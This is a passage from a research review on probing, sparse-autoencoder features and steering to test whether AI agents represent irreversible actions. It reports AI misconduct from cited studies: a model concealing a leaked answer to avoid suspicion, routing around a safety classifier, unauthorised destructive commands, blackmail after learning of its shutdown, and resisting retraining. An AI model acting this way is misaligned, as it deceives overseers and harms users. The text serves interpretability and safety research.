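Sun and Kazakov also repeated the whole procedure, including training the probes, on other benchmarks and mostly found similar results. This shows that probes can find dependencies in several domains, but not that the model represents them the same way in each. Testing that requires applying a probe trained in one domain to another without retraining it.

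### When a rival concept transfers

Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because harm, missing permission and writing data can occur across commands, tools and domains just as irreversibility can. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained probes for unsafe content on six benchmarks and tested them on a seventh. Across nine models, the better methods reached a pooled AUROC of 0.889. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* reports a direction for starting a tool call that transfers across tools, domains and forms of request. Neither unsafe content nor starting a tool call is the same as irreversibility, but a probe for either could score well across the transfer matrix if that property correlated with the irreversibility label in every family.

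Suppose that in each family, 80 of 100 irreversible actions and 20 of 100 reversible ones are harmful. A probe that detects only harm ranks an irreversible action above a reversible one in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and ties in 32%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.80 in every cell, close to the average transfer AUROC of 0.82 in the invented abstract matrix.

As with the agent's decision to hold back, the remedy is to score the probe separately on harmful and harmless actions. Sun and Kazakov did this with tool names. When they compared only pairs of calls with the same two names, their AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.774, so names explained only part of the original score.

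Each group has to contain both labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tests whether a model's activations predict correct answers. The confound is whether the question concerns events after the model's training data ends. Restricting the test to earlier events removes the confound, but models answer easy questions about those events correctly, so the paper added obscure facts that the model was likely to get wrong. An irreversibility dataset similarly needs harmful actions that the agent can undo, such as the forced push described earlier.

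The groups must also match closely. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a probe for malicious instructions displayed in banners on an agent's screen. Harmless banners with the same colour, font, position and approximate length as the malicious ones scored above clean screens with an AUROC of 0.993, and the probe distinguished them from the malicious banners with an AUROC of only 0.718. A harmless banner with a different colour, length and style hardly changed the probe's score (AUROC 0.537 against clean screens), so using only that control would have made the probe look specific to malicious content. Each comparison used just 20 banners, but the gap between the two controls is large.

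A probe can pass the test within groups and still respond to the rival property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) explains this with a score of the form T + αN, where T is the target property, N is the rival and α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose T is 1 for irreversible actions and 0 for reversible ones, N is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for harmless ones, and α = 0.5. Irreversible actions then score 1.5 if harmful and 1 if harmless, while reversible ones score 0.5 and 0. Every irreversible action scores higher than every reversible one, so the AUROC is 1 overall and within each group, even though harm also raises the score. A researcher can detect this by checking whether harmful actions score higher than harmless ones among irreversible actions, and again among reversible actions.

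Klein also edited texts to change only the rival. In one experiment, probes distinguished biographies of surgeons from biographies of nurses after training on data in which gender matched the occupational stereotype 90% of the time. On Qwen2.5-7B, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one in AUROC, but changing only the subject's gender shifted their scores by 9 to 42% of the average gap between surgeons and nurses. Training on balanced data nearly eliminated the net shift. An equivalent edit for an agent would add or remove the operator's approval and leave the backup unchanged.

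### Removing a rival's direction

A researcher can also test how well the probe transfers after removing the direction for a rival feature, such as harm, from the stored activations. To find the harm direction, the researcher subtracts the average activation of harmless actions from that of harmful ones, once for irreversible actions and once for reversible ones. Doing this separately keeps irreversibility out of the estimate of harm. The researcher then removes both resulting directions from every activation, trains a new probe and recomputes the transfer matrix.

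In Klein's occupation experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, this procedure cut the effect of changing gender from 22% of the gap to 7%, with almost no loss of AUROC. Some sensitivity to gender remained, so a probe that still transfers after the removal may still rely slightly on harm. The researcher should repeat the edits that change only harm and report how far the scores move.

If transfer gets worse after the harm direction is removed, the original probe may have relied on harm. But the removal may also have damaged the representation of irreversibility, because the two directions can overlap. In Klein's restaurant reviews, the directions for opinions about food and service had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. At a cosine of 0.8, removing one direction leaves only √(1 − 0.8²) = 60% of the other's length. Comparing the old and new probes on equally harmful actions helps separate these explanations. Harm can't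 help either probe tell those actions apart, so a drop in AUROC would mean the removal had also taken away information about irreversibility.

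## Examining what activates individual internal features

A probe finds the direction that best fits a researcher's labels, and the researcher then has to find out what else activates that direction. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher can instead search an existing dictionary of features for one that seems to track irreversibility. A feature is easier to inspect than a probe because researchers can read the texts on which it is most active. However, a short label can suggest a much broader meaning than the feature has.

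### What an SAE computes

Most SAEs add a constant vector b to the weighted sum of features:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each feature has a direction d and an activation z on the current token. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) calls a product such as z₁d₁ one feature's contribution to the reconstruction.

For an invented example in three dimensions, let b = (0, 0, 0.5), and suppose two features are active, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) and activations 2 and 5. The SAE then reconstructs h as (2, 3, 4.5). If h is actually (2.1, 2.8, 4.5), the remainder is (0.1, −0.2, 0), and searching the features cannot find information that the model stores only in that remainder.

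Each feature has its own detector,

z_j = max(0, e_j·h + c_j)

which works like a linear probe that outputs zero below a cut-off. Training adjusts all these vectors to keep the remainder small while penalising the sum of the z values. *LangFIR* (2026), which looks for features specific to one language, describes two other ways to keep most values at zero: keeping only the K largest, or learning a threshold. The detector e_j determines when a feature is active and d_j determines what it then adds to the reconstruction, and these two vectors can differ.

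### Searching the dictionary

To find features that may represent irreversibility, a researcher can start with the pairs of prompts that differ only in what the backup covers. For each feature, the researcher compares the activations in the two prompts at the marker that opens the tool call, then ranks the features by how often their activation is higher in the irreversible version.

Some features will rank high by luck. Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 features and the researcher takes one pair from each of the 40 training templates. A feature that varies at random has about a 0.11% chance of being more active in the irreversible version in at least 30 of the 40 pairs. If every feature varied like this, about 18 would meet that threshold. Also requiring at least 8 out of 10 on pairs from the held-out templates would leave about one of them.

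Recording activations at the marker may also miss relevant features. A feature might be active while the model reads that no copy remains, but inactive by the time it writes the call. Recording the highest activation anywhere in the prompt would catch this feature, but it would also catch features that merely respond to the documentation's vocabulary.

The researcher then reads the texts on which the surviving features are most active. Tatsat and Shater had a language model condense such texts into short labels, and checked these against a public database of feature descriptions. However, reading only these texts can't reveal cases where a feature should have been active but wasn't.

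The label therefore needs testing on new text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that features chosen by contrasting written reasoning with direct answers may respond to words common in such reasoning, like "wait" and "but". It tests this by inserting a few of these words into text that involves no reasoning and checking whether they are enough to activate the feature. For irreversibility, the researcher could put "delete" into a recipe and, separately, describe a permanent loss without any alarming words.

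The activations below are invented.

| New text | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe: "delete the salt if the stock is already salted" | 7.2 | 0 |
| `rm -rf build/`, on a folder that the agent can rebuild | 6.5 | 0.3 |
| `archive.finalize()`, with bland documentation that no other copy will remain | 0 | 5.8 |
| The same call, with documentation that a second copy will remain | 0 | 0.4 |
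| Sending an invoice as requested, with immediate delivery | 0 | 4.9 |
| A forced push that disrupts a colleague's work, while the agent holds a copy | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Feature A responds to a harmless recipe but not to the purge call, so it seems to respond to wording. Feature B responds to the purge call but not to the recipe. The two `archive.finalize()` rows are the most useful for B because the call is identical and only the second copy differs. Harm and missing permission are poor explanations for B because the invoice is permitted and harmless, while the forced push is harmful but recoverable. Six texts are far too few for a real test. Even a feature that tracks irreversibility perfectly can have no effect on what the agent does, and checking for an effect requires an intervention such as steering.

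### Features observed in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports many features that were active during agents' misconduct. The researchers studied early versions of the model, using an SAE trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through it.

An automated pipeline chose features to monitor by comparing contrasting texts for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. Irreversibility isn't among the concepts the card names. The researchers then flagged training transcripts on which a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted these transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This is a sensible way to find misconduct, but because those groups were removed, the published examples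 can't show how often wording alone activates a feature.

One flagged transcript involved a code change that required deleting files. A bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it decided to empty the files instead. While it considered this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Permanence is a poor explanation, because the task required deleting the files anyway. Anthropic suggests that the model was ignoring an implied restriction and represented this as wrong. If so, the feature was responding to missing permission. Restoring the deletion tool would test this. If the feature is inactive when the model deletes the same files with that tool, it was probably responding to the workaround.

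In another transcript, a safety classifier blocked the model from writing a flag called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` into a script. The model acknowledged that the block was right, then planned to leave the flag out and add a comment telling the user to supply it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote the comment, although the text mentioned none of these. This is decent evidence that the features don't respond only to the words being written. But activations also carry information from earlier text, which here included the alarming flag and the model's admission that the block was right. To control for this, researchers could keep the earlier text and have the model write a harmless comment instead.

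A lexical explanation is harder to rule out in a third case, where the model was searching for credentials. A feature for unsafe or risky code peaked when the model suggested `gdb` and `dd`, which can read a running program's memory. The plan was risky, but a feature that only recognised the tools' names would have peaked at the same place.

The observation closest to irreversibility came from a case with no destructive command. The model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer. A "point of no return" feature was active as the model noted that it now had the data. The model later submitted the leaked value, with a widened confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

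No file disappeared, and the query changed nothing in the database. A feature that recognised only deletion commands would have had nothing to respond to, so this one probably has a meaning beyond file commands. What the model couldn't reverse was having seen the answer. (A developer could remove the answer from the context, so by the definition used for labelling tool calls, this wouldn't count as irreversible.)

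One transcript can't show what that broader meaning is. The model had seen something it couldn't unsee, but it had also broken a rule and found something useful. It had also reached a turning point, and "point of no return" is a stock phrase in fiction. With thousands of features to choose from, a researcher could easily find one whose name fits such a moment. Separating these explanations requires matched controls. The table below lists proposed controls and shows whether the feature should be active in each if it represents only the property at the head of the column.

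| Version of the transcript | Can't be undone | Broken rule | Useful find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forbidden answer appears | active | active | active |
| The answer appears, and the instructions allow reading it | active | silent | active |
| A forbidden but useless record appears | active | active | silent |
| The agent deletes the only copy of a file, as requested | active | silent | silent |
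| The agent deletes a backed-up file, as requested | silent | silent | silent |

The feature was active after the answer had appeared. When the model wrote the overly broad query, Anthropic found no concerning features active, which fits its view that the leak was an accident. To explain why an agent holds back, a feature would have to be active before the agent makes the call.

### Descriptions of activations in plain language

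Anthropic's second source of evidence about the leaked answer was an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. It produced the phrase "I cannot undo seeing this information". The April card warns that the verbalizer may invent details, so this phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds. The card treats a concept as solidly supported only if it appears consistently in the verbalizer's output, especially across several tokens.

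Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) is more cautious. It relies mainly on natural language autoencoders, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced to describe activations without labelled examples. The card doesn't treat these descriptions as reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. A description alone indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, but doesn't show that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

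In one test conversation, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to retraining and disavowed sabotage, while the descriptions mentioned weighing sabotage. Anthropic notes that the conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objection to retraining, so the subject alone could have prompted the mention of sabotage. Similarly, a conversation about data loss could prompt a description that mentions permanence through its subject alone.

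*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether accurate reconstruction makes the descriptions trustworthy. Training begins with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The experimenters altered these guesses for autoencoders that describe Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the autoencoders were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements. But when training started from entirely implausible guesses, the autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A researcher can still use the descriptions to find candidates, then check whether the descriptions stop mentioning permanence when the documentation mentions a backup.

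### A risk probe that could recognise the tool

Tatsat and Shater's risk probe combines 1,000 SAE features rather than relying on any single one. Of the 968 tools, 920 are labelled low risk, 27 medium and 21 high. These keyword-based labels attach to tool names, so `sendemail` and `execute_command` are always high risk, and an `execute_command` call that lists a folder has the same label as one that erases it.

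Activations before a call often reveal which tool comes next, so the probes could succeed by recognising the tool. They were right 90.3% of the time on GPT-OSS 20B and 88.5% on Gemma 3 27B, but always answering "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that they detect risk. The probes did identify 49 of 69 high-risk calls on GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 on Gemma, while always answering "low" would have identified none. To find out whether they used more than the tool's identity, a researcher would have to test them on unfamiliar tools or relabel each call by its consequence.

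On Gemma, the five features listed as most important for risk all concern passwords, accounts or logging in. Tatsat and Shater take this as a sign that the probe uses contextual cues about consequences, and not just tool names. But the high-risk tools include `modifypassword`, `forgotpassword` and `getusertoken`, so a feature that is active whenever passwords come up would predict the high-risk label well. The five features listed for GPT-OSS are more varied, and include one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", but none of the labels for either model mentions loss or permanence.

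On a second benchmark with different tools, the probes agreed with the assigned risk level only 46.6% of the time on GPT-OSS and 43.7% on Gemma. In one trading episode, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps high risk, including looking up order details and account information, although only placing the order was labelled high risk. Tatsat and Shater rightly point out that the risk levels assigned to the new tools are themselves uncertain. Still, rating a look-up as high risk suggests that the probe was responding more to the subject of the episode than to the consequences of each step.

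Probes trained on the raw activations did better on the original dataset than probes trained on features, with accuracies of 94.0% and 96.3%. Tatsat and Shater accept lower accuracy in order to use features that people can inspect. But the gap matters to a researcher trying to establish whether a concept exists, because the features a probe uses may lack information that is in the activations.

### When the search finds only words

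An SAE can miss an abstract representation that the model has. Finding features for `DROP TABLE`, `shred` and "purge", but nothing like Feature B, therefore doesn't show that the model recognises only words.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with grader awareness, a model's awareness during training that something will grade its work. Natural-language descriptions suggested that it was common in some coding tasks. In those tasks, directions built from contrasting prompts aligned more strongly with activations from the transcripts that the descriptions had marked as aware. But the researchers couldn't measure grader awareness with SAEs. They suspect that the dictionary lacked the right features or that their method of interpreting features missed them, and that both problems may arise because the concept is complex and compositional. Irreversibility is also compositional, since it depends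 on the call, its target and any backup of that target.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how an SAE can spread a concept across several features, using an easily checked concept, the first letter of a word. In one SAE, one feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L", which is an example of *feature splitting*. The split does little harm here because a researcher can find both features and combine them.

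*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. One feature seemed to mark words starting with "s", but it did not activate on "short". Another feature, which activated on variants of "short", had absorbed the information, so its direction included a "starts with s" component. That component was only about a fifth as strong as in the main feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting the "short" feature to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and the effect largely vanished once the researchers removed that component from the feature's direction.

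The penalty on the z values causes this. Suppose an irreversible `DROP TABLE` adds two perpendicular vectors of length one to the activation, u for "can't be undone" and v for the command. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, incur a penalty of 2. A single feature with direction (u + v)/√2 and activation √2 produces the same sum with a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general one stops activating on `DROP TABLE`. A researcher who reads the combined feature's strongest examples will see only `DROP TABLE` and label the feature lexical.

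Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser SAEs had more of it, and none matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. They assume that the specific property always implies the general one, just as the word "short" always starts with "s". `DROP TABLE` doesn't always mean permanent loss, so it meets this condition only approximately. A near-perfect association in the training text might be enough to cause absorption, but that is a guess.

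A researcher can also look for a representation of irreversibility that is spread across several features. They train a linear probe for irreversibility on several kinds of action, then collect the prompts that it classifies correctly even though every candidate feature is inactive. They then check which other features are active on those prompts and whether their directions point partly along the probe's weight vector. If the features for `DROP TABLE`, `shred` and instant bank transfers all point partly that way, each may contain part of a general representation.

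The probe must be trained on other commands. Otherwise it could learn each command's own direction, and the overlap would not be evidence of an abstract representation. It must also have passed the tests that separate irreversibility from harm, because all three features could share a component for harm. If the features share no component, that is some evidence against an abstract representation, but the information about irreversibility could still be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

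## Changing the representation and measuring what the agent does

Even if a probe for irreversibility passes the transfer tests, the agent may never use the information that the probe reads. To find out, researchers have to change the activations while the agent works and count how often it goes ahead with the call.

### Adding, removing and replacing a direction

Let v be the candidate direction, scaled to length one. Steering gives h′ = h + αv, and ablation gives h′ = h − (v·h)v.

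In an invented two-dimensional example, v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), so the component of h along v is v·h = 11. Steering with α = 2 gives (6.2, 11.6), whose component along v is 13, and ablation gives (−1.6, 1.2), whose component is 0.

The state is *sufficient* for caution if adding v makes the agent hold back where it would otherwise go ahead, and *necessary* if removing v makes the agent go ahead where it would otherwise hold back. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) says that any direction that reliably mediates a behaviour should pass both tests, but a direction can pass one and fail the other. For instance, if an agent responds to both alarming words and permanence, the words alone may be enough to stop it at `DROP TABLE`. Removing v would then change nothing there, even though v normally contributes to the agent's caution.

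Ablation also has a technical flaw, which is that zero may not be a neutral value. Suppose the component along v averages 11 before irreversible calls and 8 before reversible ones. Setting it to 0 moves the activation far outside its usual range, and the agent may behave oddly for that reason alone. A gentler version sets the component to a chosen value c:

h′ = h + (c − v·h)v

Setting c = 8 makes the activation's component along v match that of an activation before a reversible call, and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Ablation is the special case c = 0. For any c, researchers should apply the change at many layers and at every token after the documentation, because later layers may otherwise recover the information from unaltered tokens.

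An early demonstration of steering, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and added five times the difference to its activations at layer 6. The model then completed "I hate you because" with "you are the best person in my life". Researchers now usually use the difference between mean activations over many prompts, a method that *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also calls contrastive activation addition.

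The choice of which activations to average strongly affects how well steering works. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed in three models, changed only the source of the direction, and found large differences. The strongest directions came from points where the model was about to produce the target behaviour. This is a problem for a study of irreversibility, because activations at those points also encode the decision to hold back. A direction taken from the marker that opens a tool call might steer well only because it contains that decision. Researchers can reduce this problem by building the direction v from pairs of prompts that differ in reversibility but on which the agent made the same choice.

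### Patching between a run with a backup and one without

Unlike steering, activation patching does not require choosing a strength. In this proposed experiment, the agent reads documentation for `archive.finalize()` that mentions two copies of the records, one on a local disk and one on a remote server. The call purges only the local copy in the first run and both copies in the second. Researchers copy activations from the first run, the donor, into the same layer and token position of the second, the recipient.

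Suppose the agent makes the call in 90% of donor runs and 20% of recipient runs, and patching raises the recipient's rate to 69%. The patch has then transferred

(69 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 70%

of the difference. Researchers should also patch in the opposite direction and check that the agent becomes more cautious.

A patch copies everything that differs between the two runs, including any decision the agent has already made. A large effect from patching at the marker that opens the tool call may therefore be weak evidence of why the agent held back. To narrow what the patch copies, researchers can put the documentation before the operator's request and patch at the end of the documentation, when the agent doesn't yet know what it has to decide. They can also patch only the component along v, by setting c in the replacement formula to the donor's value of v·h.

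The second method allows a causal version of the transfer test. Researchers could take c from a run about a bank transfer that the bank can still cancel, and insert it into the run about the archive. If the agent then purges the records more often, the two domains probably share a state that affects the choice of tool. A control patch from a run in which only the coverage of a virus scan differs should have no effect.

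Patching, which replaces an agent's activations with those from another run, can change its action even when steering fails. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried to move an agent's next action to an intended target by steering its activations during 12 tokens of reasoning. This worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering with a random direction. Patching the activations at all 12 tokens produced the donor run's action in 20.8% of pairs. The steering failure therefore didn't show that the reasoning had no influence on the action. The paper had no direction known to work on this model, so the failure could have come from using the wrong direction or from this kind of steering being too weak.

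Researchers should count only changes in the predicted direction, because many kinds of damage to the model could change its action. In the same experiments, skipping a single component of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases.

### Predictions for the two clean-up calls

An agent that sometimes stops at `rm -rf build/`, which looks alarming but is reversible, and sometimes at `archive.finalize()`, which looks bland but is irreversible, probably has several reasons for stopping, and v may represent any one of them. The table gives the expected change in how often the agent stops. "Removing v" means setting the component along v to the value it usually has when the property is absent. The last column gives the expected change when the component is set to its value from a run in which a second copy of the records survives.

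| If v stands for | Adding v at either call | Removing v at `rm -rf build/` | Removing v at `archive.finalize()` | Taking v's value from the second-copy run, at `archive.finalize()` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract irreversibility | more stops | little change | fewer stops | fewer stops |
| Alarming words | more stops | fewer stops | little change | little change |
| Harm | more stops | little change | fewer stops | fewer stops |
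| Missing permission | more stops | fewer stops | fewer stops | little change |
| Writing instead of reading | more stops | fewer stops | fewer stops | little change |
| The decision to hold back, whatever the reason | more stops | fewer stops | fewer stops | fewer stops |

Adding v is the easiest experiment to run, but the predicted result is the same in every row. Removing v is more informative because it can change the agent's behaviour only where the state was already active.

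Harm and irreversibility still have identical rows, but the requested invoice and the recoverable forced push can separate them here too. Removing a direction for irreversibility should make the agent less hesitant to send the invoice without affecting the forced push. Removing a direction for harm should reduce hesitation only on the forced push. Both calls need prompts on which the agent hesitates reasonably often, because an agent that always sends the invoice can't become less hesitant.

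Also removing a direction for alarming words makes the test stricter. In an invented example, the agent stops at `rm -rf build/` in 40% of runs and at `archive.finalize()` in 60%. Removing the irreversibility direction changes these rates to 38% and 12%, while removing the direction for alarming words changes them to 9% and 57%. Each removal sharply lowers the rate for one call and barely changes it for the other, so general damage to the model can't explain either result.

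### Following the consequences of an edit

Adding v could also be informative if researchers measure more than whether the agent stops. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) separates two ways steering can work. It may write a state that the model uses in later steps, or it may only bias later steps towards one output.

To find a case of the first kind, the paper trained models with 7 billion parameters to keep a written record of a system that changes by known rules. It then edited the internal representation of one recorded state without changing the visible text. The models applied the next rule to the edited state, and when the rule changed, the answer changed accordingly. An edit that only pushed the models towards one answer would not have produced this pattern. The paper cautions that other edits that change behaviour may not work this way.

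An equivalent test for irreversibility, which nobody appears to have run, would give the agent a tool for making backups. If v represents the call being irreversible, an agent steered along v has a reason to copy the records before going ahead. If v represents missing permission, the agent should ask the operator instead, since a backup wouldn't authorise the call. If v only makes refusal more likely, the agent should decline even when making a backup would take a single command. Researchers would have to check that the unsteered agent uses the backup tool when the documentation plainly describes a permanent loss.

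### Anthropic's experiments on destructive actions

The Mythos Preview system card reports the closest published experiment to the full test. Anthropic studied "irreversible or hard-to-reverse operations" in sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. An operation counted only if the user hadn't adequately authorised it or if it broke an explicit constraint. Examples include force-pushing over another developer's branch, running `rm -rf` on files that the user hadn't asked to delete, and changing a production database in response to a diagnostic question.

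This definition mixes irreversibility with missing permission, and some of the examples are better described as unauthorised than irreversible. For instance, bypassing Git's automatic checks with `--no-verify` breaks a rule but may be easy to undo.

The researchers found destructive actions in internal transcripts, cut each transcript just before the action, and had the model generate new continuations. They could then steer the model during the continuation and measure how often it made a destructive tool call. The prompts were realistic, and the researchers measured the model's tool calls rather than its opinions about them. But the model had taken a destructive action in every original transcript. The experiment therefore shows what makes these actions more or less likely in situations where the model is prone to them, which may differ from what stops the model from taking them in ordinary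 work.

The researchers steered with a large panel of candidates, consisting of SAE features, vectors for emotions and vectors for personas. Emotion vectors stand for concepts such as calm or frustration. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had studied such representations in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three groups of representations had reliable effects:

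| Steering towards | Examples | Deliberation before acting | Destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions | peaceful, relaxed | less | more |
| Negative emotions | frustration, paranoia | more | fewer |
| Rigorous personas | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | more | fewer |

Deliberation here means the continuation contained a block of written reasoning. The card's text gives the direction of these effects but no numbers for their size.

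Calm made the model more destructive, which is somewhat surprising. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and think, which usually leads it to consider the risks. Activations in unsteered transcripts are consistent with this. In the actions leading up to a destructive call, positive emotion vectors were more active, and negative emotion and rigour vectors were less active, than in similar transcripts where the model went on to deliberate.

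None of the three groups is a representation of irreversibility, and the card names no irreversibility feature among the reliable causes. This is only weak evidence that the model lacks one, because the researchers chose the candidate features beforehand by what they expected to matter, and the results could include only those features. A representation of irreversibility might also affect the model's actions through deliberation. Calm could then make the model more destructive by cutting short the reasoning in which it would have noticed that a loss was permanent.

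A follow-up could test this by steering towards calm while forcing the model to deliberate. If most of the extra destructive calls disappeared, calm would be causing them mainly by making the model skip deliberation. Researchers could then remove a candidate irreversibility direction during the forced reasoning and see whether the destructive calls came back.

The results also come from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which behaved destructively more often than the final one. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training, so the same steering may work differently on the released model.

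### When more of a feature means less of the behaviour

In another experiment, Anthropic steered the "unsafe and risky code" feature on the transcript in which the model had searched for credentials and the feature had been active.

Strongly amplifying this feature suppressed the search, often because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This suggests that the feature does not simply promote risky behaviour. Steering in the opposite direction also suppressed the search, but the model then pursued the task by ordinary means and never considered the risky route. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

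Anthropic suggests that such features encode both the content of a forbidden action and a negative connotation, so weak steering makes the idea more salient while strong steering triggers refusal. In support of this, the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represented intense, negative emotions. The top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each had a modest cosine similarity of 0.13 with the feature. This is far higher than is typical for random vectors of the same dimension, but it leaves most of the feature's direction unexplained.

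A feature for permanent loss could easily have the same dual role. Weak steering might make deletion more likely by bringing it to the agent's attention, while strong steering might make the agent refuse. A study that tested only one strength could therefore conclude either that the feature encourages deletion or that it prevents it. Researchers should test several strengths in both directions and report the results at each one, along with what the agent did instead of making the deletion call.

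This also creates a problem for a common summary of results, the destructive rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering, which Anthropic reported for the emotion and persona vectors. The subtraction is useful because it cancels out any disturbance that has the same effect in both directions. But suppose an agent makes a destructive call in 50% of unsteered runs and in 20% of runs steered in either direction. The difference is zero, although both interventions had a large effect and may have worked through different mechanisms.

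### What Zenity Labs' controls imply

Steering also changes behaviour just by disturbing the model. In the blackmail test described earlier, steering with the direction that Zenity Labs built for desperation raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to about 20%. Steering with a random direction gave a rate only three percentage points lower.

A difference of three percentage points is hard to detect. If the true rates were 20% and 17%, an experimenter would need roughly 2,600 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 runs per condition, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

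Before steering, the evidence that desperation led the agent to retaliate had looked convincing. Zenity Labs built the emotion directions by comparing short stories about each emotion with neutral text. In the test scenario, an AI assistant clearing a company's inbox learns that an executive plans to shut the assistant down and is having an affair. As the transcript moved towards retaliation, the activations moved towards desperation and anger and away from calm.

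The company also compared two transcripts that were identical for their first 12,704 tokens. The activations were the same up to that point, so they could not predict which transcript would escalate. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the same text always produces the same activations in such a model, whatever those activations represent. The steering controls are much better evidence.

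Zenity Labs argues that a random vector alone is an inadequate control. Its own random vector exposed the problem, but a random vector won't always do so. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction mostly points where activations hardly vary, and it may have little effect on later layers. Directions for real but irrelevant concepts are more likely to affect the computation. In this experiment, the geography direction raised the blackmail rate about as much as the random vector did.

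A claim about irreversibility has more competitors than a claim about desperation, so it needs more controls:

| Control | Explanation it would expose |
|---|---|
| At least 19 random directions of the same length | any disturbance changes how often the agent stops |
| Directions for unrelated concepts, built in the same way | any meaningful direction does |
| A direction for alarming words | the candidate works by making the command look dangerous |
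| Directions for harm, missing permission and writing | a rival concept causes the caution |
| A direction for the decision to hold back | the candidate contains the decision and not its reason |
| A direction already known to change the choice of tool | a failed intervention was too weak to have shown anything |
| Harmless tasks run with the candidate removed | the removal damaged the agent's general ability |

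The comparison uses 19 random directions because a candidate no different from them would then have the largest effect of all 20 only one time in 20.

Removing v should change the agent's behaviour more than removing a control direction does, and the change should be concentrated on irreversible calls. The second condition is needed because directions may differ in how much they disturb the model. In an invented example with matched pairs, the agent stops at 60% of irreversible calls and 15% of reversible ones. After researchers remove v, it stops at 20% and 12%, so the rate falls by 40 points for irreversible calls and 3 for reversible ones, a difference of 37 points. If removing a random direction instead gives 50% and 10%, the falls are 10 and 5 points, a difference of 5. A general disturbance can change both rates, but there is no obvious reason it would change one so much more than the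 other.

### Says Block, Still Acts

Steering experiments require far fewer resources if researchers ask the model for a verdict instead of letting it act. The study of missing permission by Chen and colleagues shows why this shortcut is risky. It tested Qwen3-32B, Gemma3-27B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on scenarios involving code repositories, data and access rights.

For the ALLOW or BLOCK judgement, the researchers measured

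m_J = log p(ALLOW) − log p(BLOCK)

and for the choice of tool call,

m_A = ℓ(target) − log Σ exp ℓ(alternative)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token of a call, the target is the call that the policy forbids, and the sum runs over the other available calls. A lower m_A means a weaker preference for the forbidden call.

On 60 scenarios from held-out families, the models often judged correctly and still preferred the forbidden call. Qwen did so in 16, Mistral in 35 and Gemma in all 60. The probe results described earlier suggest that the models hadn't simply lost the relevant information.

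To find out what controls each outcome, the researchers computed the gradient of m_J with respect to the activation, which gives the direction in which a small step changes the judgement fastest. They averaged these gradients over training scenarios to get a judgement direction, and did the same with m_A to get an action direction. They then scaled the two directions to the same size and added each to a single activation at the last token of the prompt.

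The judgement direction changed judgements more reliably than actions. In Mistral, adding and subtracting it moved the judgement in opposite ways in all 60 scenarios at every depth tested, but its effects on action had opposite signs in only 17 to 67% of scenarios, depending on the depth. Its effect on the preference for the forbidden call was at most 11% of the action direction's effect at any strength. In Gemma at layer 32, the average effect went slightly the wrong way.

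The method itself produces some of this gap. The researchers compute the action direction from the gradient of the same quantity they then measure, so it has an advantage over a direction built for any other purpose. A fairer test is whether the judgement direction does better than a random one.

Chen and colleagues included that comparison in a second experiment, where the model processed the words "Safety judgment: BLOCK" and then chose an action in the same text. They steered the activation just before the word BLOCK and kept the word fixed. The table shows the average shift towards the safe answer or the safe action.

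| Measurement | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, after steering with the judgement direction | 4.173 | 18.729 | 6.033 |
| Later action, after the same steering | 0.0009 | −0.0001 | 0.0013 |
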